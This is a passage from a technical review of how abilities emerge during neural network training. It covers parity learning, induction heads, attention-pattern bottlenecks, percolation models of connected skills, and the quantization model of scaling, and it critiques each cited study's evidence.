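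dw/dt = w^(k−1)

while the average gradient leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged. For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled. In blocks of 100 bits, however, each relevant weight must still compete with 99 irrelevant ones, and the error is 49.8 per cent.

The error stays above 49 per cent for about two-thirds of the training time with 100 bits per block, and for about 97 per cent with 10,000 bits. The paper proves that, for any k of at least 3, this fraction approaches 1 as the blocks grow. The visible change therefore becomes sharper with system size, as a strict transition requires, although the weights follow a smooth curve in every case. The change is sudden relative to the wait before it, as with the plateaus in the previous section, and does not involve a sudden change in which solution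 is best.

This network also combines the two leading explanations. As in the conjunction argument, its lead over guessing is the product of the leads in the separate blocks. At the halfway point, each weighted sum has the sign of its relevant bit 58 per cent of the time. That is a lead of 0.16, where 0 is guessing and 1 is always right, so the network's lead is 0.16³, or about 0.004. But each weight's growth rate is also a product of the other weights, so the parts speed one another up instead of improving independently. A later section covers networks that must learn many parities at once.

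### Forecasts from models that still fail

Nobody has a full description of the algorithms in a large language model, so researchers need progress measures that don't depend on one. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues obtained one by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a task, when they still performed at chance on it. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved that stage earlier still.

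The method describes accuracy with a flat line that bends upwards:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which accuracy begins to rise, and A and B are constants. The bend moves with the number D of fine-tuning examples according to

E = k × (log D)^α + C

with k, α and C fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts where a model without fine-tuning will begin to succeed.

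Snell and colleagues fitted these curves to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to test how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded across about a fourfold increase in compute for MMLU and GSM8K, and a twofold increase for CommonsenseQA and CoLA. That range is useful but short, and the GSM8K figure counts the earliest success even though a later forecast narrowly missed. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

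Early success after fine-tuning might mean that the model already had most of the ability and needed only a little help to use it, or that fine-tuning quickly taught the missing part. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals a latent ability or speeds up an internal transition, so their forecasts are weaker evidence of gradual internal progress than the measurements on arithmetic and parity.

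Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used internal signs to predict when abilities would emerge in individual training runs of small language models and networks that grok. He chose abilities whose internal precursors earlier research had identified. His predicted intervals, each 300 steps wide, contained the true time of emergence in all 15 held-out runs, though with so few runs the true success rate could be little over 80 per cent. A rule based on training loss also ranked the runs almost perfectly, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

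One of Howe's tests shows why a precursor is not enough to predict an ability. He built an artificial language in which the precursor was useful on its own, then blocked the final ability from forming. The precursor gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs, while a rule that also required the other parts of the mechanism gave none.

### What this changes in the phase-transition account

These experiments are evidence against the claim that a representation must reorganise when performance jumps. In modular addition, the circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs before the jump, and in parity the relevant weights had been growing since the first step. A steep training curve therefore can't show when the internal change happened or how long it took.

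Gradual progress inside the network does not refute phase transitions in the strict sense, which concern the preferred solution rather than the path training takes to it. A network could move gradually towards a solution that becomes available only above a sharp threshold, as in the theory of parallelograms. Pracher and colleagues cite work by Rubin and others that relates grokking in two-layer networks to a first-order transition. To test such a claim, researchers would have to train many networks on each side of the threshold until they settle. They would then have to repeat the experiment with larger tables of numbers to see whether the threshold narrows, because a threshold measured only for ten numbers can't show this.

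Gradual growth in these tasks also does not show that all abilities form gradually. In modular addition the waves add up, so even a weak wave helps. A circuit whose parts are useless until all of them are present may be harder to build in small steps. Language models contain at least one well-studied circuit of this kind, the induction head.

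## Attention patterns that must form before an ability appears

An induction head lets a transformer continue a pattern that has already occurred in its input. Suppose the input is K R T M K, with one token per letter. R followed the first K, so R is a reasonable prediction for the next token. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of that token into the current position.

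| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | R | T | M | K |
| Mark | none | K | R | T | M |

In the later layer, the induction head matches the last K to the mark K at position 2 and raises the score of the token there, R. This works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training.

Each head depends on the other. Without the marks, a search for K finds only the first K itself, and copying from there would predict another K. The marks also do nothing to continue the pattern unless the search uses them.

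### When induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how induction heads formed in 34 transformers, with one training run each. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if, when a sequence of random tokens was repeated, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th.

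In models with at least two layers, this difference was below 0.15 early on. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed nearly constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token was about 50 per cent higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models, which cannot pass marks from one layer to the next, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

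Individual predictions changed as they would if the models were copying earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments that induction heads cause most in-context learning, and grade the evidence. The table lists their grades for the weaker claim that the heads cause some in-context learning.

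| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change of design moves both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No data |
| The same heads also match abstract patterns | Not graded | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should help prediction | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
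| Large models resemble small ones | Not graded | Analogy |

Only removing heads from fully trained models counts as causal evidence in this grading. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The design change is more informative about the timing. In attention, each position has a key, a vector that heads compare with a query vector. The researchers let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, so one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This suggests that having to form a previous-token head first had delayed in-context learning.

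The evidence on large models is weaker. The researchers saved those models only each time the number of training steps doubled, and the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so the data cannot show how abrupt the change was. Other abilities that need several layers may also have appeared in the same window and contributed to the gain.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Removing every induction head reduced the two smaller models to chance on artificial token sequences, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The trained models therefore needed induction heads for that task, but the result does not establish how much these heads contribute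 on ordinary text.

After induction heads formed during training, the in-context learning score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads can therefore explain a jump in a training curve, but on this measure, a plot of score against model size would be nearly flat for models with more than one layer.

### A conjunction inside the network

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", the 2023 paper that worked out the wave algorithm for modular addition, proposes in an appendix that sudden changes are inherent to circuits whose parts depend on each other. Training strengthens a part only if this lowers the loss. In a circuit that needs two attention heads, strengthening one hardly helps when neither exists, so training barely develops either. As one head takes shape, improving the other lowers the loss more, and both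 develop faster.

Suppose the circuit's benefit is p × m, where p is the strength of the marks and m is the strength of the search, each between 0 and 1. Raising p by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the benefit when both start at 0.01, but 0.005, or 50 times as much, when both start at 0.5. Two weights in successive layers of a linear network strengthen each other in the same way, which produces the long plateaus that Saxe and colleagues derived.

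Such a circuit fits both leading explanations, as does the parity network of Barak and colleagues. It works only when every part is in place, as in the combined-skills account, and that requirement also causes the representation to change rapidly. Researchers can test an ordinary sub-skill with its own questions before the task score changes, but a half-formed previous-token head may produce no behaviour to test, so they would have to look for it inside the network.

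The appendix considers three ways in which such a circuit could get started:

- A part may first be useful for another purpose, as a light-sensitive membrane is useful before an eye has a lens.
- The weights may drift by chance until both parts half exist.
- The random initial weights may already contain faint versions of many circuits, and training may strengthen the useful ones. A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens, for instance, includes the previous token in its mixture, so a search for that token would already help slightly.

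Another experiment in the same paper shows that the first possibility, usefulness for another purpose, cannot be the whole explanation. While studying the role of limited data in grokking, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of random tokens, each with one repeated stretch. The previous token alone gives no information about the next in such a sequence, so a previous-token head is useless by itself. The loss still dropped sharply as induction heads formed, although the network saw new sequences at every step and could not have memorised them. The researchers favour faint initial circuits as the explanation but suspect that all three possibilities contribute. They present the argument as speculation, and it does not predict how long a plateau should last.

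### Supplying the missing pattern

If a network stalls because it lacks the right attention pattern, supplying that pattern should end the plateau. Gopalani and Hu tested this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), using a transformer with one layer and one head. The input is 16 random numbers, and the network must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input begins 5, 14, 3, the output begins 5, 2, 0. Each output requires attention to only one or two positions.

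The network quickly learned to copy the first number, but its loss then stayed almost flat before dropping suddenly. During the plateau, it tended to repeat the same number in its output, while the share of its attention on the right positions was already rising. That share rose more gradually than accuracy did.

Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start of training, and the network learned faster. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted longer. In another test, they froze the input embeddings and the weights that set the attention pattern, both taken from a finished network, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. This removed the plateau. The plateau remained when they instead froze the finished feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, or the finished embeddings and output layer.

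These interventions are good evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this network. However, the task makes that result more likely, because a network that attends to the right two numbers only has to add them.

### Random arrival times in language models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bottleneck in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each, and tested four abilities with one prompt each: repeating a string of numbers, completing "atten" with "tion" when the word had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

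All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million could repeat the string by the end of training, but some smaller models never learned to. The ability appeared at very different times among models of the same size, but on average it appeared earlier in larger models. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. However, for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise could have been gradual between them.

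To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it. They recorded each head's attention pattern while the later checkpoint processed the prompt. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern and leaving the weights unchanged. This identified the 16 heads whose patterns most increased the probability of the right answer. Transferring all 16 patterns together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Transferring fewer had a smaller effect, so the ability did not depend on a single head.

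The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right patterns, even though it could not produce them. This is stronger evidence than a pattern and an ability appearing together, but a transferred pattern can contain much of the answer. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head's attention moved from "John" to "Mary" when the ability appeared. Forcing an earlier model to attend to "Mary" supplies the name to copy, whatever change in the network led the later model to select it. The experiment shows that attention was the missing step, but the underlying change may have occurred in layers that feed into the attention heads. The 16 heads were also chosen by their effect on the same prompt, which makes their combined effect look as large as possible.

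Using single prompts also limits the result. Different prompts for the same task began to work at different times, so average accuracy across many prompts would rise more gradually than accuracy on a single prompt. In the models with 410 million parameters, two prompts for the repetition task shared an average of 6 of their 16 most influential heads. By the researchers' measure, this overlap was nearly five times what would be expected by chance, although in one of the seven runs it was only 1.4 times. The two prompts therefore seem to share part of their circuit.

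Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, the network received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in steps, one each time the network learned an output bit. At one of these steps, two attention heads narrowed their attention from nearly every position to the relevant ones. When the researchers raised the attention scores at the right positions, the network learned the whole task almost immediately. The loss curve then resembled a single earlier step, so the intervention mainly removed the wait before the improvement and did less to make the improvement gradual.

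The second task used a row of coloured cells, in which each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the network had help attending to the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length. The task requires the same skills at every length, so the number of skills cannot explain why the plateaus grew longer.

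Networks with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding it. This might explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier, but their experiments do not test it directly. In the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, however, extra neurons did not seem to search independently.

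The Pythia models in the study are very small by 2026 standards, and the four abilities are simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way. The attention patterns in their artificial tasks also depend only on position, whereas an induction head's pattern depends on the content of the tokens.

### Suppressing the attention structure for grammar

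Supplying a pattern can show that its absence was limiting a network, but testing whether the ability can develop without the pattern requires preventing the pattern from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by how well attention alone recovered the grammatical links in a sentence, and tested the model's grasp of grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable.

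In all three training runs, the attention structure formed within a brief window at the start of a steep drop in loss, around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply only afterwards. The changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics.

The researchers then trained new models with an extra loss term that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. In other models, the term rewarded this attention, or penalised it for only the first 3,000 steps. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

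| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the attention structure was suppressed throughout training, neither it nor grammatical ability showed its usual sharp rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim, because the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' lead over guessing, which scores 0.5 on BLiMP. The researchers acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of what the structure provides. The penalty may also have blocked attention that was useful for reasons other than grammar.

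Encouraging the structure did not improve BLiMP accuracy at 100,000 steps, and it made the loss much worse. This may be because different ways of predicting words compete. Models penalized for forming the structure had their own drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy. When they lifted the penalty well before that drop, the grammatical structure formed sooner than usual. When they lifted it much later, the usual spike never came. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models.

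A long period of suppression prevented the structure from forming, which the composition argument alone does not explain. If the network only had to assemble the parts of a circuit, suppression should only have delayed the structure. What the network had already learned also affected whether the structure could form.

### Sharp and gradual gains in one network

The composition argument suggests that a skill should appear less abruptly if its parts are useful separately. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied a relevant case in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained small transformers on sequences of 200 facts such as "dc = c", in which the letters stand for elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that follows certain rules, like adding hours on a clock. The letters change meaning between sequences, so the network must work out their relationships from the facts in each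 one.

The skills appeared in the same order across seeds. The network first learned where equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong to the same group. The loss then dropped sharply as the network learned to copy answers, first from identical facts and then from facts with the two letters swapped. A single head did most of the copying. When the researchers took its activity from a sequence that contained an answer to copy and inserted it into one that didn't, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08.

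The network then improved more gradually, and simultaneously, at recognising the identity element (which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition) and at cancellation, which rules out answers incompatible with earlier facts. Last, it learned to combine several facts using the associative law, but it answered only about 60 per cent of those questions correctly.

Identity recognition has two parts. Suppose the question is "dp =" and d is the identity, so the answer is p. One mechanism raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity. The first mechanism alone would let the network choose correctly half the time, and accuracy on identity questions did reach about 50 per cent when it appeared. Having only one part of an induction circuit brings no comparable benefit. This difference could explain why identity recognition developed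 in stages, but the researchers did not test the idea by intervening in training. They suggest that identity recognition and cancellation build on copying, and that the two improved together because both work by lowering the scores of wrong answers.

Whether a change counts as sharp or gradual depends partly on how it is described. Todd and colleagues also report an abrupt rise in accuracy on questions where copying was impossible. Identity recognition and cancellation can solve about two-thirds of those questions, yet the paper says both skills improved gradually. Using the same measure for each change, such as the number of training steps between 10 and 90 per cent of final accuracy, would make the comparison clearer.

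## Thresholds that arise when many skills become connected

An induction circuit needs only a few attention heads, but sudden changes can also involve thousands of skills. Suppose a network can combine only some pairs of its skills. As it learns to combine more pairs, most of its skills can suddenly become connected, even if it learns them at a steady rate. Percolation theory describes thresholds of this kind.

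### How a giant cluster forms

Take a large number of separate nodes and add links between pairs of them at random. At first the links create only small clusters. Once the nodes have more than one link each on average, a giant cluster appears, which contains a sizeable share of all the nodes however many there are. Let c be the average number of links per node and S the share of nodes in the giant cluster. A node lies outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which in a large network has a probability of exp(−cS). Therefore

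S = 1 − exp(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. When c is just above 1, S is about 2(c − 1). If the nodes are skills, S⁴ is the chance that four randomly chosen skills all belong to the cluster.

| Average links per node (c) | Share in the giant cluster (S) | Chance that four skills all belong (S⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 40% |
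| 3 | 0.94 | 78% |

This is a continuous phase transition in the strict sense, with c as the control parameter and S as the order parameter. The threshold is slightly blurred in a finite network. At c = 1, the largest cluster holds roughly a tenth of the nodes in a network of 1,000, but only about a hundredth in a network of a million.

If each skill's success rate rises smoothly, the product of those rates also rises smoothly, with no threshold. In percolation on a random graph, links can also accumulate smoothly, but there is no giant cluster until c, the average number of links per node, reaches 1.

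Percolation explains an abrupt start better than it explains a rise over a narrow range. The number of links must grow about 2.4-fold for S, the share of skills in the largest connected cluster, to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. The threshold is also hard to see in the score on a task that needs several skills, because that score stays close to zero for some time after the large cluster appears.

### An invented language with hidden classes

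In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) looked for such a threshold in small transformers trained on an invented language. The language has 900 entities, like "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, like "tall". The researchers divided both equally among ten classes that share no properties, and linked each entity to a random 15 per cent of its class's properties. A grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints determine which words can occur together.

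The models learned to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing given words. They saw new sentences at every step, so this was not grokking.

They acquired the structure of the language in three stages:

- After about 100 steps, they produced grammatical sentences.
- At about 1,000 steps, they learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Accuracy on this rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and the loss dropped abruptly.
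- At roughly 10,000 steps, they began to learn which descriptive properties suit which entities. Until then, accuracy had stayed near 10 per cent, which is chance with ten classes. It then grew with the logarithm of training time and reached 30 to 35 per cent.

Scores on unscrambling and on writing with given words improved shortly after the second and third changes. Lubana and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases like this, where several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure they share. They calculate that memorising pairs could have raised accuracy on descriptive properties to only about 15 per cent by the third stage, and 20 per cent at best. The models must therefore have accepted pairs they had never seen together.

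Percolation is one possible explanation. The training data can be drawn as a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a link between each pair that appears together in a training sentence. If the data includes "a man walks", "a man is tall" and "a lawyer walks", a path of three links runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "tall". This path provides some basis for the model to treat "a lawyer is tall" as valid. No path leads from "lawyer" to "rings", because only telephones ring. Once a class has a giant cluster, such paths connect a large share of its entities and properties.

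For E entities and K properties, the theory predicts a threshold of about √(E × K) links, or about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible entity-property pairs in the main experiment. If links accumulate steadily during training, the time to reach the transition should grow in proportion to √K.

### How well the measurements fit

Lubana and colleagues trained models on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties (K). When they divided the number of training steps by √K, the points at which accuracy on descriptive properties began to grow aligned, which they call a strong qualitative match. However, K varied only 2.6-fold, which should delay the transition only 1.6-fold. They also held the number of entities constant, so the comparison tested only part of the formula.

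Unscrambling scaled differently. For sentences about descriptive properties, the transition moved in proportion to K^1.5, delaying it about 4.2-fold over the same range. When the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptive properties stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation for this but suspect that other mechanisms learned at the same time affect the result.

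The theory also does not cover the most sudden change, the jump at about 1,000 steps. This jump came at the same time regardless of the number of properties, so the percolation threshold cannot have set its timing. The theory does cover a bend followed by slow growth. A continuous transition can produce that shape, but it does not take performance from chance to high accuracy in a short time.

The predicted number of links also doesn't fit the timing of the transition. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which paired an entity with a descriptive property. The models would therefore have seen 4,000 pairs within about 130 steps, long before the transition at around 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers assume that a model must see a pair at least four times to learn it. Under that assumption, the threshold comes at about 7,300 steps, which is much closer,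 but the delay should then grow roughly as K^0.85 instead of K^0.5. Neither version of the simple model gives both the right timing and the right dependence on K.

One possible reason is that the comparison with percolation is exact only if the network can follow paths of any length. Near the threshold many paths are long, and a two-layer transformer may be able to follow only short ones. It would then need more links than the theory predicts.

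### A theory of connected skills

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, apply percolation to the skills of a whole language model. Their graph has nodes for pieces of text, concepts and skills, and it arranges the skills in levels of difficulty. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters.

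A model learns a concept from a text when it already knows every other concept in it. Suppose one text contains only concept A, another contains A and B, and a third contains B and C. The model learns A from the first text, which lets it learn B from the second and then C from the third. Without the first text, it learns none of them. Some error-correcting codes recover lost symbols in the same way, and Nayak and Varshney use the mathematics of those codes to estimate how many concepts a model learns.

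A model acquires a skill once it has learned at least one related concept and all the skill's prerequisites from the level below. Two skills at the same level become linked if enough pairs of their concepts occur together in the training texts and the model has the prerequisites for both. The theory assumes that combining skills is transitive, so a model that can combine skill 1 with skill 2, and skill 2 with skill 3, can also combine skill 1 with skill 3. A model succeeds at a task that needs m skills if paths connect them all, so its accuracy on that task is at least S^m.

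Arora and Goyal's graph, by contrast, links skills only to texts and produces no threshold. In an earlier theory, *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024), learned skills form a giant cluster only above a threshold number of texts per skill, which is about 1.5 in one case and 1.1 in the most favourable case. Nayak and Varshney object that this threshold depends on the ratio of texts to skills, whereas emergence is usually defined by model size. In their own theory, larger models are trained on more data, which adds links between skills until a giant cluster forms.

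The assumption of transitivity is doubtful. A writer who can combine rhyme with French, and rhyme with legal language, may still be unable to draft a French contract. The soft-prompt experiments described earlier also count against transitivity, because skills that worked in practised combinations often failed in new ones. Those skills were artificial, so the result may not apply to skills learned in ordinary pretraining.

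### Which predictions met data

Nayak and Varshney compare two of their results with measurements. They derive the Chinchilla rule that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion to make the best use of a growing compute budget. Equal growth follows from the theory, but the exact model sizes depend on values they chose, such as 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per piece of text. They also derive a lower limit on the excess loss, which lies below the observed values. Both comparisons test the part of the theory about how models learn concepts, but not the graph of skills.

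Nayak and Varshney illustrated emergence and plateaus numerically, using 100 levels of 1,000 skills each. Accuracy jumped on a task that drew on one level and rose smoothly on a task that drew on many neighbouring levels. On a task that drew on three separate groups of levels, it rose in stages separated by plateaus. They conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further gains. But they chose how the skills were distributed over the levels, and a different choice would have produced different plateaus. Unless researchers can measure the levels independently, a plateau could equally mark the end of progress.

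*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares such theoretical curves with measured ones, including accuracy on the MMLU exam. The shapes are similar, but this is weak evidence for percolation because many other theories also produce steps and plateaus. The paper also extends the theory to models that reason before they answer, representing their reasoning as a random search through the graph of skills.

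### A bridge between the two explanations

Percolation shares features with both leading explanations. A task needs several parts at once, as in the combined-skills account, and Nayak and Varshney multiply probabilities both in the task score and in the condition for a link. A collective quantity is also zero below a threshold and grows above it, as in a strict phase transition.

The multiplication can make a higher level of skills much more sensitive than the level below. Suppose each higher skill has three prerequisites, and higher skills would average five links each if every prerequisite were in place. Two higher skills can link only if all six of their prerequisites are in the lower cluster. When that cluster holds 58 per cent of the lower skills, the chance is about 4 per cent, so higher skills average only 0.2 links and have no giant cluster. When it holds 80 per cent, the chance is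 26 per cent, the average rises to about 1.3 links, and a cluster forms with about 40 per cent of the higher skills.

How sharply S rises also depends on the rule for forming links. Suppose pairs of skills drawn from a set of 1,000 occur together at random, and two skills become linked only after they have done so five times. S then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent as the amount of text grows by only 23 per cent. If one occurrence were enough, the text would have to grow to about 2.4 times its starting amount for the same climb. A steep curve may therefore be better evidence of how links form than of percolation.

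If success on a task is simply the product of success on each of its skills, the task should improve only as those skills improve. Under percolation, many different combinations of skills that already work separately should begin to work at about the same time, even if the skills themselves have barely changed.

### Looking for the graph in language models

The main objection is that the researchers supplied the graph. Lubana and colleagues built it into their data, and Nayak and Varshney built it into their theory. Natural language is also less tidy than a set of classes that share no properties. People and telephones can both be old, so a path leads from "telephone" through "old" and "man" to "walks". A model that accepted every connected pair would therefore accept "the telephone walks". To avoid this error, it would have to use the number of properties two things share as well as whether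 a path exists.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model trained on ordinary text can reorganise its representations around a new graph. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model long sequences of unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand". The words came from a random walk on a grid, so each word was a neighbour on the grid of the one before. They kept the model's weights fixed and varied only the length of the text.

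Park and colleagues measured how far apart the model's representations of neighbouring words were, and how much probability it gave to valid next words. The representations of neighbours moved closer together as the text grew longer. Shortly after the distance between them reached its minimum, the probability of valid words began to rise rapidly. Copying neighbours seen earlier in the text could not explain the shape of the rise. They call the reorganisation sudden, although one of their captions describes it as continuous.

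The result shows that a pretrained model's representations can take on the structure of a graph, but the experimenters again supplied that graph. A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), finds that models often cannot use such representations flexibly, so a well-organised representation may not be enough for a new ability.

Other researchers define a network from the reasoning that a model writes out. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), each node is a stretch of text between two points where the model could plausibly continue in different ways. Each link carries the probability of one continuation, so a solution is a path through the network. To study how learning changes such a network, the paper uses a much simpler model, a "minimal, idealized representation" of the network.

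*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) develops the idea for models trained by reinforcement learning. It compares systems at three scales, the simplest of which has no neural network. In all three, learning had two stages, and answers first became shorter and then longer. This agreement makes the idea plausible, but the shared pattern in answer length does not show that a giant cluster of skills formed.

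*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) provides a more direct measurement, using six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Hu linked two tokens if their input vectors were sufficiently similar, then lowered the required similarity to add more links. At an average of one link per token, the largest cluster held between 0.6 and 5 per cent of the vocabulary. It reached half the vocabulary only at an average of 6 to 11 links per token, compared with the 1.4 predicted for random links. Random vectors with the same averages and correlations formed much larger clusters, so the fragmentation reflects something specific to the trained models.

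However, tokens are not skills, and between 26 and 42 per cent of the links joined tokens that differed only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Hu also varied the similarity requirement in finished models, not the amount of training. The result therefore does not test whether skills connect suddenly as a model learns, but it suggests that researchers should not assume links in a language model are random. Lubana and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers look for the relevant structures in the public Pythia checkpoints. None of these later studies tracks a network of skills across checkpoints to test whether performance on a task improves when the skills connect.

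## Discrete skills, smooth average loss, and chance between training runs

The average loss of neural networks falls smoothly, which is puzzling if they acquire skills suddenly. One explanation is that the average combines a very large number of small jumps that happen at different times. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

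### Skills learned whole, in order of use

The theory's basic units are quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. It makes three assumptions:

- A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which quanta it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
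- The frequency with which predictions call for a quantum falls as a power law from the most used to the least used.

If k is a quantum's place in the order, the probability that a prediction needs it is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) ÷ ζ(α+1)

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the excess loss comes entirely from the ones it still lacks:

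L − a = (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ (b − a) × n^−α ÷ (α × ζ(α+1))

This is a power law in n. The table gives the result for α = 1 and b − a = 1.

| Quanta learned | Excess loss left | Cut in excess loss from the last quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Once a network has learned ten quanta, learning ten times as many reduces the excess loss to about a tenth. Learning the thousandth quantum takes the network from failing to passing a test of that one skill, but lowers the remaining excess loss by only a thousandth.

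To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes the same number of parameters, so the excess loss falls as N^−α with model size N. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn any quantum, the number it learns grows as D^(1/(α+1)) with the amount of data D, and the excess loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)). With α = 1, a network given a hundred times as much data learns only ten times as many quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning to motivate a joint law in which parameters and unique data both limit the number of skills.

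Michaud and colleagues suggest that a task improves suddenly if it depends on one quantum or on several that are close together in the order, and gradually if its quanta are spread out. The improvement is gradual only if each quantum helps by itself. If the task needs all of them at once, its score stays flat until the network learns the rarest one.

### From parities to ordinary text

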